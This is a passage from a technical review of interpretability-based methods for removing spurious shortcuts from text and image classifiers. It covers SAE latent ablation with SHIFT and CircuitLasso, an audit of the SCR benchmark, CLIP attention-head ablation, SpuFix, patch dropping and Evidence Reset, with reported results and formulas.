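If a latent represents something that belongs to the network itself, an SAE retrained from a different random starting point, or seed, should contain a latent whose ablation has the same effect. In November 2026, Li tested this on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, which varied in network, layer or dictionary size, he trained five SAEs that differed only in their seed. He sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each latent with one in each of the other four SAEs, using the one-to-one matching with the best overall agreement between directions.

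Li then ablated the two latents of a pair separately and recorded how each ablation changed the network's output on the same 500 images. If $\boldsymbol\delta$ and $\boldsymbol\delta'$ are the two changes, the pair passed when

$$\frac{\sum\|\boldsymbol\delta'-\boldsymbol\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\boldsymbol\delta\|^2} \le 0.25$$

with sums over the images. The second ablation could therefore differ from the first by at most half the size of the first one's effect.

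| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 |

No pair passed when Li used SAEs whose directions had stayed random, or when he shuffled the matches among trained latents, so the passes were not due to a lenient test. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their latents agreed well in both the direction they add and the direction they respond to. Two latents can add the same direction to the representation but be active on different parts of an image.

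A pair might fail because the second SAE split one feature among several latents. Li checked this by replacing the matched latent with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's latents. This raised the number of passing pairs only from 304 to 345 in the worst setting, so splitting explains few of the failures.

When someone removes a shortcut by ablating a "water background" latent, the result may therefore depend partly on which SAE they trained. Repeating the ablation with a second SAE would reveal this. Comparing what the two latents add at the edited layer takes less computation, and it correctly predicted the outcome for about 99% of Li's pairs. Li sampled latents at random and trained his SAEs on only 4,000 images, so latents that a person picks from a larger SAE as clear and important could be more stable. He also tried to check whether the latents that passed kept their meaning,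 but more than nine in ten did not correspond to any labelled object in the images.

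## Removing features from text classifiers

Ablating a latent could make a classifier more accurate even if, as often happened in Li's experiments, a second autoencoder has no latent with the same function. Marks and colleagues used SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to test whether ablating latents improves accuracy in their classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses.

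### SHIFT on a small language model

The classifier consists of the language model Pythia-70M, which stays fixed throughout, and a linear readout. Marks and colleagues averaged activations from the model's next-to-last layer over all tokens in each biography, then fitted the readout to these averages by logistic regression. They tuned the training settings to get a good ordinary classifier, not to improve SHIFT's results.

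SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much zeroing each SAE latent would change the classifier's loss on the biased set, and keep the latents with a large effect. Marks and colleagues had SAEs for the word embeddings and for every layer of the model, and they kept 67 latents.
2. Inspect each of these latents and decide whether it is relevant to the task. The person deciding looks at the passages of general text that activate the latent most, and at the words whose probability changes most when it is ablated.
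3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the classifier runs. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the 67.
4. Optionally, fit the readout again on the same biased set, with the ablation in place.

No step uses a gender label or a biography of a female professor or male nurse.

The table gives the results on the balanced set, in percent. The middle column is the share of answers that match the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender scores 50.

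| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, readout retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |

Ablation alone closed most of the gap to the oracle, a classifier trained on balanced data, and retraining the readout closed almost all of the rest.

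The two skylines use the balanced set to choose what to remove, which SHIFT is not allowed to do. From the same 67 latents, the feature skyline ablates the 55 that contribute most to the match between the classifier's answers and gender. SHIFT equalled the feature skyline's profession accuracy and beat its worst-group accuracy by 13 points. This may be because some latents that contribute strongly to the match with gender also carry information about profession, and a person who reads their descriptions would keep them.

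The neuron skyline does the same with 55 individual neurons, replacing each with its average, and it did much worse. Marks and colleagues also wanted to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They asked machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of the most influential units in this classifier from 0 to 100. Neurons averaged 36.0 and SAE latents 81.5.

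The concept bottleneck is an alternative method that doesn't require an SAE. It trains a new linear classifier on the biased set, using only 20 numbers per biography as input. Each number measures how similar the biography's representation is to that of a keyword, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" or "faculty".

The first two columns also show what SHIFT costs. The balanced set has four groups of equal size, so if $P$ is the profession accuracy and $G$ is the share of answers that match gender, then

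$$\text{accuracy on male professors and female nurses} = P + G - 0.5$$

$$\text{accuracy on female professors and male nurses} = P - G + 0.5$$

Ablation raised accuracy on female professors and male nurses from 24.5% to 84.5%, and lowered it on male professors and female nurses from 99.3% to 92.5%. Retraining raised these accuracies to 91.1% and 95.1%, respectively. On new data with the same makeup as the biased set, the original classifier would be more accurate than either the ablated or the retrained one.

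### How much of the task is single words

In these biographies, gender may be an unusually easy shortcut to remove. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, repeats the experiment with different subsets of the 55 latents. Ten of the latents come from the SAE for the word embeddings, where the model has not yet combined words with their context, so these ten can respond only to individual tokens.

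| Latents ablated | Correct profession | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| The 10 at the embeddings | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| The 45 in later layers | 84.0 | 58.5 |

Latents that amount to a list of words such as "she" and "her" can therefore provide most of the benefit. The post also tries deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training an ordinary probe on the remaining text. A probe on layer 1 of Pythia-70M reached 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. A probe on layer 4 reached only 86.5%. With another model, a probe on the word embeddings alone reached 92.7%, so the task hardly requires a language model.

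Deleting words worked less well on the full *Bias in Bios* dataset, where De-Arteaga and colleagues still found significant differences in accuracy between men and women. Professors and nurses may simply be easy to tell apart by their vocabulary.

This criticism applies more to the test than to the method. Deleting words works only if someone already suspects gender and can list the words that reveal it, whereas step 2 of SHIFT could expose a shortcut that nobody had thought of. But the shortcut in this experiment was already known, and a more convincing test would use one that is spread across the meaning of a text. The post suggests removing irrelevant latents from the models that score chatbot answers during training, to see whether the resulting chatbots are less prone to flattery.

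### Larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, compared SHIFT with a cheaper method on two larger language models. Their method, CircuitLasso, avoids estimating the effect of each latent inside the network. It averages each latent's activation over a biography and fits a linear classifier directly to these averages $\mathbf z$, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero:

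$$\hat{\mathbf a} = \arg\min_{\mathbf a}\; \mathcal L(y,\, \mathbf a^\top \mathbf z) + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A person then inspects the latents with the largest weights and sets those related to gender to zero. On the largest model, finding the candidate latents and running the classifier took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, not counting inspection time.

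The figures for Pythia-70M without removal, with the concept bottleneck and with SHIFT are identical to those of Marks and colleagues, so they were evidently taken from that work rather than replicated. CircuitLasso scored 90.5% on that model and 75.8% on the worst group, close to SHIFT. The results for the two Gemma models were very different.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, correct profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, correct profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
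|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| CircuitLasso, ablation only | 77.5 | 50.5 | 81.5 | 69.8 |
| Sparse probe | 90.5 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT, readout retrained | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso, readout retrained | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

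On Gemma-2-2B, ablation alone raised profession accuracy by 3.2 points, and retraining the readout afterwards added another 21.4. On Gemma-2-9B, the two steps added 6.3 and 18.9 points. On Pythia-70M, ablation added more than retraining did, 26.6 points compared with 4.6. Worst-group accuracy rose substantially with ablation alone in both Gemma models, but on Gemma-2-2B it remained below the 50% expected from random guessing.

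Retraining on balanced data can correct a biased readout without any ablation, so it matters which data the retraining used. Marks and colleagues refitted the readout on the biased set and left the language model unchanged. Yin and colleagues describe their retraining as similar to that step, so they presumably used the biased set too. Without ablation, refitting the readout on that set would reproduce the original classifier, so the ablation must have contributed something the retraining needed.

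### Why ablation alone fell short

Premise 5 of the argument for ablation is that the rest of the network, left unchanged, will predict well from what remains. The Gemma results contradict this premise and help show where the failure occurs.

The failure seems to come from the old readout, rather than from leftover gender information or the loss of the core feature. After SHIFT's ablation, the gender score was 51.6 for Gemma-2-2B and 52.8 for Gemma-2-9B, where 50 means no dependence. A new linear readout could still predict the profession from the same ablated representation with 94–96% accuracy. CircuitLasso supports this explanation. Its classifier reads the latents directly, so there are no later layers for the ablation to disrupt, but ablation alone still gave only 77.5% accuracy on Gemma-2-2B.

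A small example shows how a readout can fail even when the ablation is perfect. Suppose a latent for "female" has an activation of 2 for women and 0 for men, and another coordinate is +1 for nurses and −1 for professors. A readout fitted to the biased set predicts "nurse" when this score is positive:

$$3 \times \text{female} + \text{profession} - 3$$

| Person | Score before ablation | "Female" set to 0 | "Female" set to its average, 1 |
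|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Male nurse | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Female professor | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| Male professor | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Before ablation, the classifier mislabels both male nurses and female professors. Setting the "female" latent to zero makes the scores independent of gender and leaves the profession coordinate intact, but the classifier now labels everyone a professor, and its accuracy stays at 50%. This happens because the constant −3 was there to balance the latent's contribution, which is now zero.

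Retraining the readout on the biased set solves this. With the latent at zero, only profession distinguishes the two classes, so the new readout has to use it, and the constant moves to a suitable value. The retrained classifier is also correct for male nurses and female professors, although the training set contains neither. In this example, setting the latent to its average instead of zero would have worked without retraining.

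The results for Gemma-2-2B are consistent with this kind of problem. If the ablated classifier ignored gender, its accuracy would be about the same for men and women in the same profession. With the worst group at 43.7%, accuracy would then be about 44% for one profession and would have to be near 100% for the other to give the overall 72.8%, as can happen when a classifier predicts one profession too often. The published averages can't rule out other patterns, and the readout may also give too little weight to profession, as in the regression models of earlier sections. Refitting only the constant would show how much of the loss comes from the offset.

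Removing latents can also have the opposite of the intended effect. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) found that ablating SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B reduced some stereotypes, but ablating the latents chosen by their effect on the output increased bias in tasks about education. The study measured bias in the model's answers, not accuracy on shifted data.

So premise 5 held fairly well for one small model and failed for two larger ones. The results still support a weaker claim, that removing the shortcut and then refitting the readout can make the classifier accurate on the balanced set. This method needs no labelled examples from the new distribution, unlike the readout retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues, which needs balanced data.

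Even then, it is not clear how much of the gain depends on ablation inside the network. The sparse probe in the table is a new linear classifier trained on a small number of SAE latents, excluding the irrelevant ones. On Gemma-2-9B, its profession accuracy came within a point of that of SHIFT with retraining, and its worst-group accuracy was slightly higher. The concept bottleneck did about as well without an SAE. All these methods use a new readout limited to information somebody has approved, which may account for most of the gain.

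### A score for removing spurious correlations

SHIFT needs a person to inspect the latents, which makes it slow to repeat. Karvonen and colleagues automated it as a test of SAE quality, the Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) score. The test trains a classifier on a biased set, ablates a fixed number of latents, and measures accuracy on a balanced set without retraining the readout. The score is

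$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before ablation and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained for the intended task on unbiased data. A score of 0 means that ablation did not help, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. A negative score means that it made the classifier worse.

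Applied to the profession accuracies above, the formula gives SHIFT a score of 0.86 on Pythia-70M, 0.13 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 on Gemma-2-9B.

The automated test ranks latents by their probe attribution scores. If the probe is the biased classifier, a language model replaces SHIFT's human judge and keeps the latents relevant to the task. Using a separate probe for the spurious attribute is faster but requires labels for that attribute. Besides the biographies, Karvonen and colleagues used Amazon reviews, with product category and star rating as the two attributes. Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81.

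They reported that the score distinguished better SAE designs from worse ones and rose on average as the SAEs trained, reaching 85% of its final value in the first tenth of training. The score therefore looked like a useful guide to SAE quality, and it became part of SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests.

### An audit of the score

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the tests in SAEBench and recommends that researchers stop using this one. The audit began with a widely used SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 65,000 latents. Over five runs with different random seeds, the average score was 0.174 when the test removed 10 latents and 0.351 when it removed 500, which means that ablation closed at most about a third of the gap to the oracle. SHIFT's score of 0.13 on the same model comes from different latents and partly different data, but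 in both cases ablation without retraining helped and still missed most of the possible gain.

The runs differed only in their random seed, so any variation between them was noise. Chanin calculated that two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.031 with 10 latents removed, or 0.086 with 500, before one could be confident that the SAEs themselves differed.

The audit then followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents removed, the score fell as training went on, so a nearly untrained SAE scored better than a finished one. With 10 removed, it fell for two of the four, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Karvonen and colleagues had found the opposite, but they removed at most 50 latents in their main test and trained their SAEs on only about 200 million tokens. The length of training can't fully explain the difference, because the score with 500 latents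 removed also fell in a second set of SAEs trained on 300 million tokens.

A falling score is suspicious but doesn't prove that the score is wrong, since nobody knows the true features of a language model. Chanin therefore also used artificial activations, built as sparse sums of 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on them and measured their true quality by matching latents to known directions and averaging the cosine similarities. The rank correlation between the SCR score and this measure depended on how many latents the test removed:

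| Latents removed | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| 10 | +0.65 |
| 50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | −0.15 |
| 500 | −0.64 |

With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. The positive result for 10 latents was not reliable either, ranging from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied how he generated the artificial data. He also built a perfect SAE, whose latents were the true directions with the correct activations. With 10 latents removed, it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

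The number of latents removed may explain part of this. In a perfect SAE, a spurious feature with its own direction has exactly one latent, so a test that removes ten latents also removes nine others, some of which may help the classifier. A worse SAE could spread the spurious feature over several latents, and removing ten would then do less harm. If this is right, the number of latents to remove should depend on the SAE and the feature. SHIFT doesn't use a fixed number because a person decides whether to remove each latent.

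The audit is evidence against using the score to rank SAEs, but it does not show that the accuracy gains are illusory. A score of 0.174 still means that the classifier became more accurate on balanced data after ablation. However, the audit undermines the expectation that SAEs with better scores on this test will eventually make ablation work well on its own.

### Partly random autoencoders

SHIFT also assumes that a latent with a clear meaning corresponds to something the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures of SAE quality support that assumption. They compared ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with versions in which some parts had to stay random. One version kept its dictionary directions at their random initial values and learned only when to activate each latent. In a second, "soft-frozen"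 version, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial value.

The soft-frozen SAEs did almost as well as the ordinary ones:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

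The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict which texts activate a latent from a short description of the latent. Causal editing tests whether changing latents alters one fact without altering others. For example, the edited model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

The second row is the most worrying for SHIFT because the person in step 2 relies on a latent having a recognisable meaning, and latents can have one even when their directions have hardly moved from random. If a latent activates on words about women, that is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses its direction for gender.

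However, "soft-frozen" directions are less random than the name suggests, because a direction that starts perpendicular to the gender direction can turn until it has a cosine of 0.6 with it and still satisfy the limit of 0.8. The SAEs with completely fixed directions did noticeably worse on editing, scoring 0.57–0.62 compared with 0.72–0.74, and reproduced much less of the variance. Learning the directions seems to matter for interventions, though a modest turn is enough to get most of the benefit.

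None of the four metrics measures accuracy after a distribution shift. The causal editing result is the closest to ablation, because causal editing also changes latents and runs the rest of the network. It suggests that SHIFT might work about as well with a soft-frozen SAE, and running SHIFT with both kinds of SAE would settle this. If it did work as well, SHIFT's success would not show that the SAE had found the network's real features. Someone who only wants an accurate classifier may not need the features to be real, as long as ablating them removes the shortcut.

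### Probing under distribution shift

Some of the best-known negative results on SAEs concern probing rather than ablation. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. According to *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026), the team found that probes trained on SAE latents generalised poorly to out-of-distribution data and did worse than probes trained directly on the language model's activations. The team said in its report's title that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about SAE probes.

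A probe on SAE latents predicts from the latents alone, so it loses any information the SAE fails to capture. SHIFT keeps that information and removes only the chosen latents. An SAE could be a poor basis for a new classifier and still be good enough to remove one shortcut from an existing one. The DeepMind result therefore doesn't directly test the argument for ablation.

Ablation could fail on a new kind of text if the latent for gender does not activate there. Setting the latent to zero would then change nothing, and the classifier could still use other traces of gender in the text. SHIFT's results don't test for this, because the balanced set of professors and nurses comes from the same collection of biographies as the biased set. The two sets differ in how often each gender appears in each profession, not in the style or language of the text.

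Narayanaswamy and colleagues tried to make the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more robust. During SAE training, they replaced a random 30% of the tokens in each text with "..." to break up words that usually occur together. Across eight out-of-distribution datasets, this improved the average AUC of SAE probes by about 1.5 points for Pythia-160M and 2.4 points for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the original activations still performed better.

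They also measured the effect of ablation, using the SCR score. For Pythia-160M, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in SAEs with about 80 latents active at a time, and from 0.08 to 0.20 in those with about 160. For Gemma-2-2B, the changes ranged from a drop of 0.015 to a gain of 0.071. Several of these differences are small enough to be noise by Chanin's estimates, and his audit gives reason to doubt that a higher score means a better SAE. The probing experiments do measure performance on shifted text but involve no ablation.

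## Removing features from image classifiers

On the larger text classifiers, most of the accuracy gain came from refitting the readout after ablation. Several methods for image classifiers don't change any weights, so they test premise 5 more directly.

### Ablating attention heads in CLIP

CLIP is a family of image models trained on pictures with text descriptions. An image encoder and a text encoder produce vectors in the same space, and training brings each picture's vector close to that of its description. To classify a picture without further training, one encodes a sentence such as "An image of a waterbird" for each class and chooses the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the picture's vector. The sentence vectors serve as a readout that has not been fitted to a biased set of bird pictures.

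Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer. Each attention layer of a transformer has several heads, which collect information from the image patches in parallel and add it to the CLS token. Apart from a normalisation step, the final image vector is a sum,

$$M(I) = \mathbf m_0 + \sum_{l,h}\mathbf c_{l,h}(I) + \sum_{l}\mathbf m_l(I)$$

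where $\mathbf c_{l,h}(I)$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds for image $I$, $\mathbf m_l(I)$ is what the rest of layer $l$ adds, and $\mathbf m_0$ is a constant starting value. Most terms matter little. When the researchers replaced every $\mathbf m_l$ in the ViT-L model with its average, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. They could also average out all the attention layers except the last four without much loss, which left 64 heads to examine.

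A head's contribution is a vector in the space that images and text share, so sentences can describe it. The researchers' algorithm, TEXTSPAN, works on one head at a time:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images.
2. From a pool of 3,498 sentences, mostly descriptions of images written by ChatGPT, choose the one along whose direction these contributions vary most.
3. Project that direction out of the contributions and out of the remaining sentences.
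4. Repeat until there are enough sentences, for example 60.

Some heads specialised. One head's top sentences were all about colours, another's were about numbers of objects, and a third's described places such as parks, subway stations and home interiors. The researchers read the descriptions, marked the heads whose descriptions were about location, and replaced each marked head's contribution with its average. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent.

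| CLIP model | No ablation | Best of five random ablations | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 |

People usually cite the 25-point gain for ViT-L, but removing the best of five random sets of heads gained 10 points. Removing arbitrary heads may help by shifting the balance between the two class scores, as changing a constant in the readout would. Because the control used the best of five draws, the additional 15 points from removing location heads are good evidence that those heads carry the shortcut in ViT-L. The advantage over random heads was only 5 to 6 points in the other two models, and ViT-H's accuracy on its worst group was still below chance.

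The ablation also left part of each head's influence in place, because it changed what the head adds directly to the final vector but not what later layers had already computed from the head's output. Gandelsman and colleagues mention these indirect effects as a limitation, and another is that many heads have no single clear role. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) later sorted heads into separate sets for the bird and the background, and most heads in the bird set mainly represented species.

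Head ablation requires no labelled birds and no training. It does require someone to know that location is the shortcut.

### Correcting one class score at a time

SpuFix, the correction method of Neuhaus and colleagues, changes class scores instead of the representation, so it can correct a feature for one class without affecting another. It starts from the 322 components that people had marked as spurious after inspecting the neural PCA of a ResNet-50. If $S_k$ is the set of marked components for class $k$, and component $l$ adds $\alpha_l(x)$ to the score $f_k(x)$, the corrected score is

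$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

The jet of water in a picture of a fountain then no longer raises the score for "fireboat", while the score for "fountain" stays the same. The formula removes only positive contributions, because a component's negative values mean something different from its positive ones.

For one photograph of a bird feeder without a bird, the network gave "hummingbird" a probability of 94%, and the feeder component contributed 3.4 to the score. Subtracting 3.4 divides the odds by about 30, so the probability falls to about 34%. In one training photograph of a hummingbird, the component was −0.9, so SpuFix would not change that score.

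The components belong to one particular network, but SpuFix can carry them over to others. For each component, it finds the direction in the second network's weighted features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ across the training images of the class:

$$\mathbf b_l \propto \sum_{s}\big(\tilde{\boldsymbol\psi}_k(x_s)-\bar{\boldsymbol\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l(x_s)$$

Here $\tilde{\boldsymbol\psi}_k(x_s)$ is the second network's representation of training image $x_s$, multiplied component by component by that network's readout weights for class $k$, and $\bar{\boldsymbol\psi}_k$ is the average over the class. SpuFix then removes the positive contributions along these directions. This requires no new labels or retraining.

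The table compares accuracy on ImageNet with mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet. An AUC of 1 means the classifier always scores real examples of a class above pictures that contain only the spurious feature.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used to find the features | 57.4% | 56.8% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.8% | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
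| ViT-B | 81.1% | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ViT-B, trained first on ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 85.9% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

SpuFix closed 36% of the gap to a perfect AUC in the original network, 21% in VOLO-D5 and only 6 to 8% in ConvNeXt-L and the first ViT-B. The result for the original network is somewhat circular, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the test pictures partly for their high values of $\alpha_l$ in that network, and SpuFix subtracts exactly those values. The smaller gains in the other networks are probably a better guide to what the method can do.

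The original network's accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell by 0.6 points. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, several of the new errors occur on pictures where cropping has removed the object, such as the puck from a picture of ice hockey. The network had previously classified these pictures correctly from the surroundings alone.

These improvements are modest and barely reduce accuracy. However, Spurious ImageNet only tests whether a classifier wrongly predicts "hummingbird" when an image shows a feeder and no bird. It doesn't measure how well the classifier recognises a hummingbird away from a feeder, which subtracting from the "hummingbird" score cannot improve.

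### Dropping patches from the image

A vision transformer can process any number of patches, so one can remove a shortcut by leaving out the patches that show it. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, find those patches without any labels for the shortcut. They start with a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on a biased dataset and a held-out validation set:

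1. Average the final representations of each image's patches, and sort the images into two clusters.
2. Take the 20 images closest to the centre of each cluster. Within these, select the 200 patches that differ most from the patches of the other cluster.
3. Have a vision-language model describe the selected patches and a language model summarise the descriptions.
4. Decide which cluster represents a shortcut.
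5. Train a nearest-neighbour classifier to recognise similar patches, and drop them from new images before the first attention layer.
6. Optionally, refit the readout on images with those patches missing.

A person can take the decision in step 4. In a study with 50 participants, people who saw only the written descriptions picked out the shortcut 91% of the time, compared with 51% by chance. The main experiments instead used a formula that chooses the cluster with the highest value of

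$$h + e^{-b_{\text{main}}} + \big(1 - e^{-b_{\text{other}}}\big)$$

where $h$ measures how far the cluster consists of a single class. The terms $b_{\text{main}}$ and $b_{\text{other}}$ are the mean squared errors of the predicted probabilities for the cluster's main class and for the other class. A high value means that the classifier is confident and right about the main class but confident and wrong about the exceptions. The formula therefore needs class labels and at least a few exceptions.

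The researchers used three datasets. In photographs of skin lesions, coloured bandages appear in half of the benign training images but in 10 of the 2,000 malignant ones. In knee X-rays, a hospital tag appears in 50% of the images of healthy knees and 2.5% of those of arthritic knees. In the third dataset, watermarks in Chinese characters are correlated with the ImageNet class "carton". The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

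| Method | Skin lesions | Knee X-rays | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 51.7 | 37.3 | 69.0 |
| Patches dropped, network unchanged | 61.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Patches dropped, readout refitted | 74.7 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Readout refitted to balanced groups | 59.3 | 41.7 | 80.3 |
| Network trained on balanced groups | 52.7 | 47.7 | 80.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 66.3 | 40.0 | 72.0 |

Just Train Twice trains a network, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them.

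Dropping the patches accounted for 42.7 of the 44.4 points gained on the knee X-rays, so the old readout worked almost as well as a new one. It accounted for only 9.3 of 23.0 points on the skin lesions and 6.0 of 18.0 on the watermarks, perhaps partly because the method missed some images. The method dropped at least one patch from every X-ray that had a tag, but from only 90% of images with bandages and 86% of those with watermarks. Missed images alone can't explain the worst-group accuracy of 61% on the skin lesions, so either the method only partly removed some bandages or the readout did not suit the remaining patches.

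Dropping patches did little damage to images without the shortcut. The method altered 5% of these images in the skin lesion dataset, none in the X-ray dataset and 8.5% in the watermark dataset. Average group accuracy rose on all three datasets.

All three shortcuts are small objects with clear edges. When Kuhn and colleagues tried CelebA, where the known shortcut is gender, the method picked out clothing colour, jewellery and neckties. These are visible signs of gender, but removing them would leave the face, which also shows gender. The researchers also left out Waterbirds, because their fine-tuned transformer already had a worst-group accuracy above 90% without correction.

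### When local removal comes too late

Dropping a patch before the first attention layer keeps its content out of the rest of the network, whereas an ablation deeper inside happens after information has already spread. Wang and Lu used their replacement test to measure how quickly information spreads in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 networks. In Waterbirds, the cue is the background, and the paired picture without the cue shows the same bird against the opposite kind of background. In UrbanCars, the cues are the background and the object beside the car, and each cue has its own pairs of pictures.

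Let $\mathbf h_l^{+}$ be the activations at layer $l$ for the original picture and $\mathbf h_l^{-}$ those for the picture without the cue. The mask $M_l$ is 1 at the positions that correspond to the cue and 0 elsewhere. The test replaces the activations at the cue's positions,

$$\tilde{\mathbf h}_l = (1-M_l)\odot \mathbf h_l^{+} + M_l\odot \mathbf h_l^{-}$$

and runs the remaining layers on the result. If $c$ is the class that the network predicted for the original picture, the withdrawability of the cue at layer $l$ is

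$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_{l,c}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{-})}$$

where $z_c(x)$ and $z_c(x^{-})$ are the scores of class $c$ for the two pictures, and $z_{l,c}$ is its score after the replacement. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 4 with a lake behind the bird and 1 with a forest. If the replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 1.3, the withdrawability there is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If the replacement at a late layer lowers it only to 3.7, the withdrawability is 0.1.

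Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which changing the cue lowered the score by at least 0.5, since otherwise there is no reliance to undo. They define a cue as locked in at the first layer where $W_l$ falls to 0.2 or less and stays there for three consecutive layers.

| Dataset | Network | Pairs in which the cue locked in | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% |
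| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 89.4% | 62% |

In most networks and images, correcting the activations at the cue's location stops working a little past the middle of the network, because the cue's traces spread to other positions. Wang and Lu measured this spread by calculating how much of the total difference between $\mathbf h_l^{+}$ and $\mathbf h_l^{-}$ lies within the cue's positions. This share usually fell well before the withdrawability did, so in the layers between, replacing the activations at the original location still undoes most of the cue's effect even though its traces are spread over the image.

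Several controls support the result. Replacing one lake with another did not produce the same pattern, so editing alone does not explain it. Enlarging the mask moved the lock-in to later layers but did not eliminate it. When the researchers chose the new backgrounds at random instead of from the opposite kind, the lock-in depths for individual pictures had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the original depths.

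Some of the effect in the vision transformer follows from the design, as in Huang and Chang's counting network, because the mask never includes the CLS token. The result also covers only replacement at particular positions, so removing a direction from the whole representation, or a head's contribution to the CLS token, could still help. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated heads in the last four layers, far beyond the usual depth of lock-in, and still improved worst-group accuracy in all three CLIP models.

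### Resetting the cue at a chosen layer

Wang and Lu used these measurements to build a correction method called Evidence Reset. A small network takes the picture and a mask of the cue as input, and selects either a layer to correct or no correction. At the selected layer, a second small network, the reset module, replaces the activations at the cue's positions with values filled in from the surrounding activations. The original classifier then processes the result with its weights unchanged.

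Both small networks need training. For each training pair, the target layer is the layer before lock-in where the cue has spread furthest while remaining removable, as measured by $(1-L_l)\,W_l$, where $L_l$ is the share of the difference that still lies within the cue's positions. The reset module learns to reproduce the activations and final prediction for the picture without the cue, and also learns from the correct labels. It has about 4.4 million weights for ResNet-50 and 2 million for ViT-B/16.

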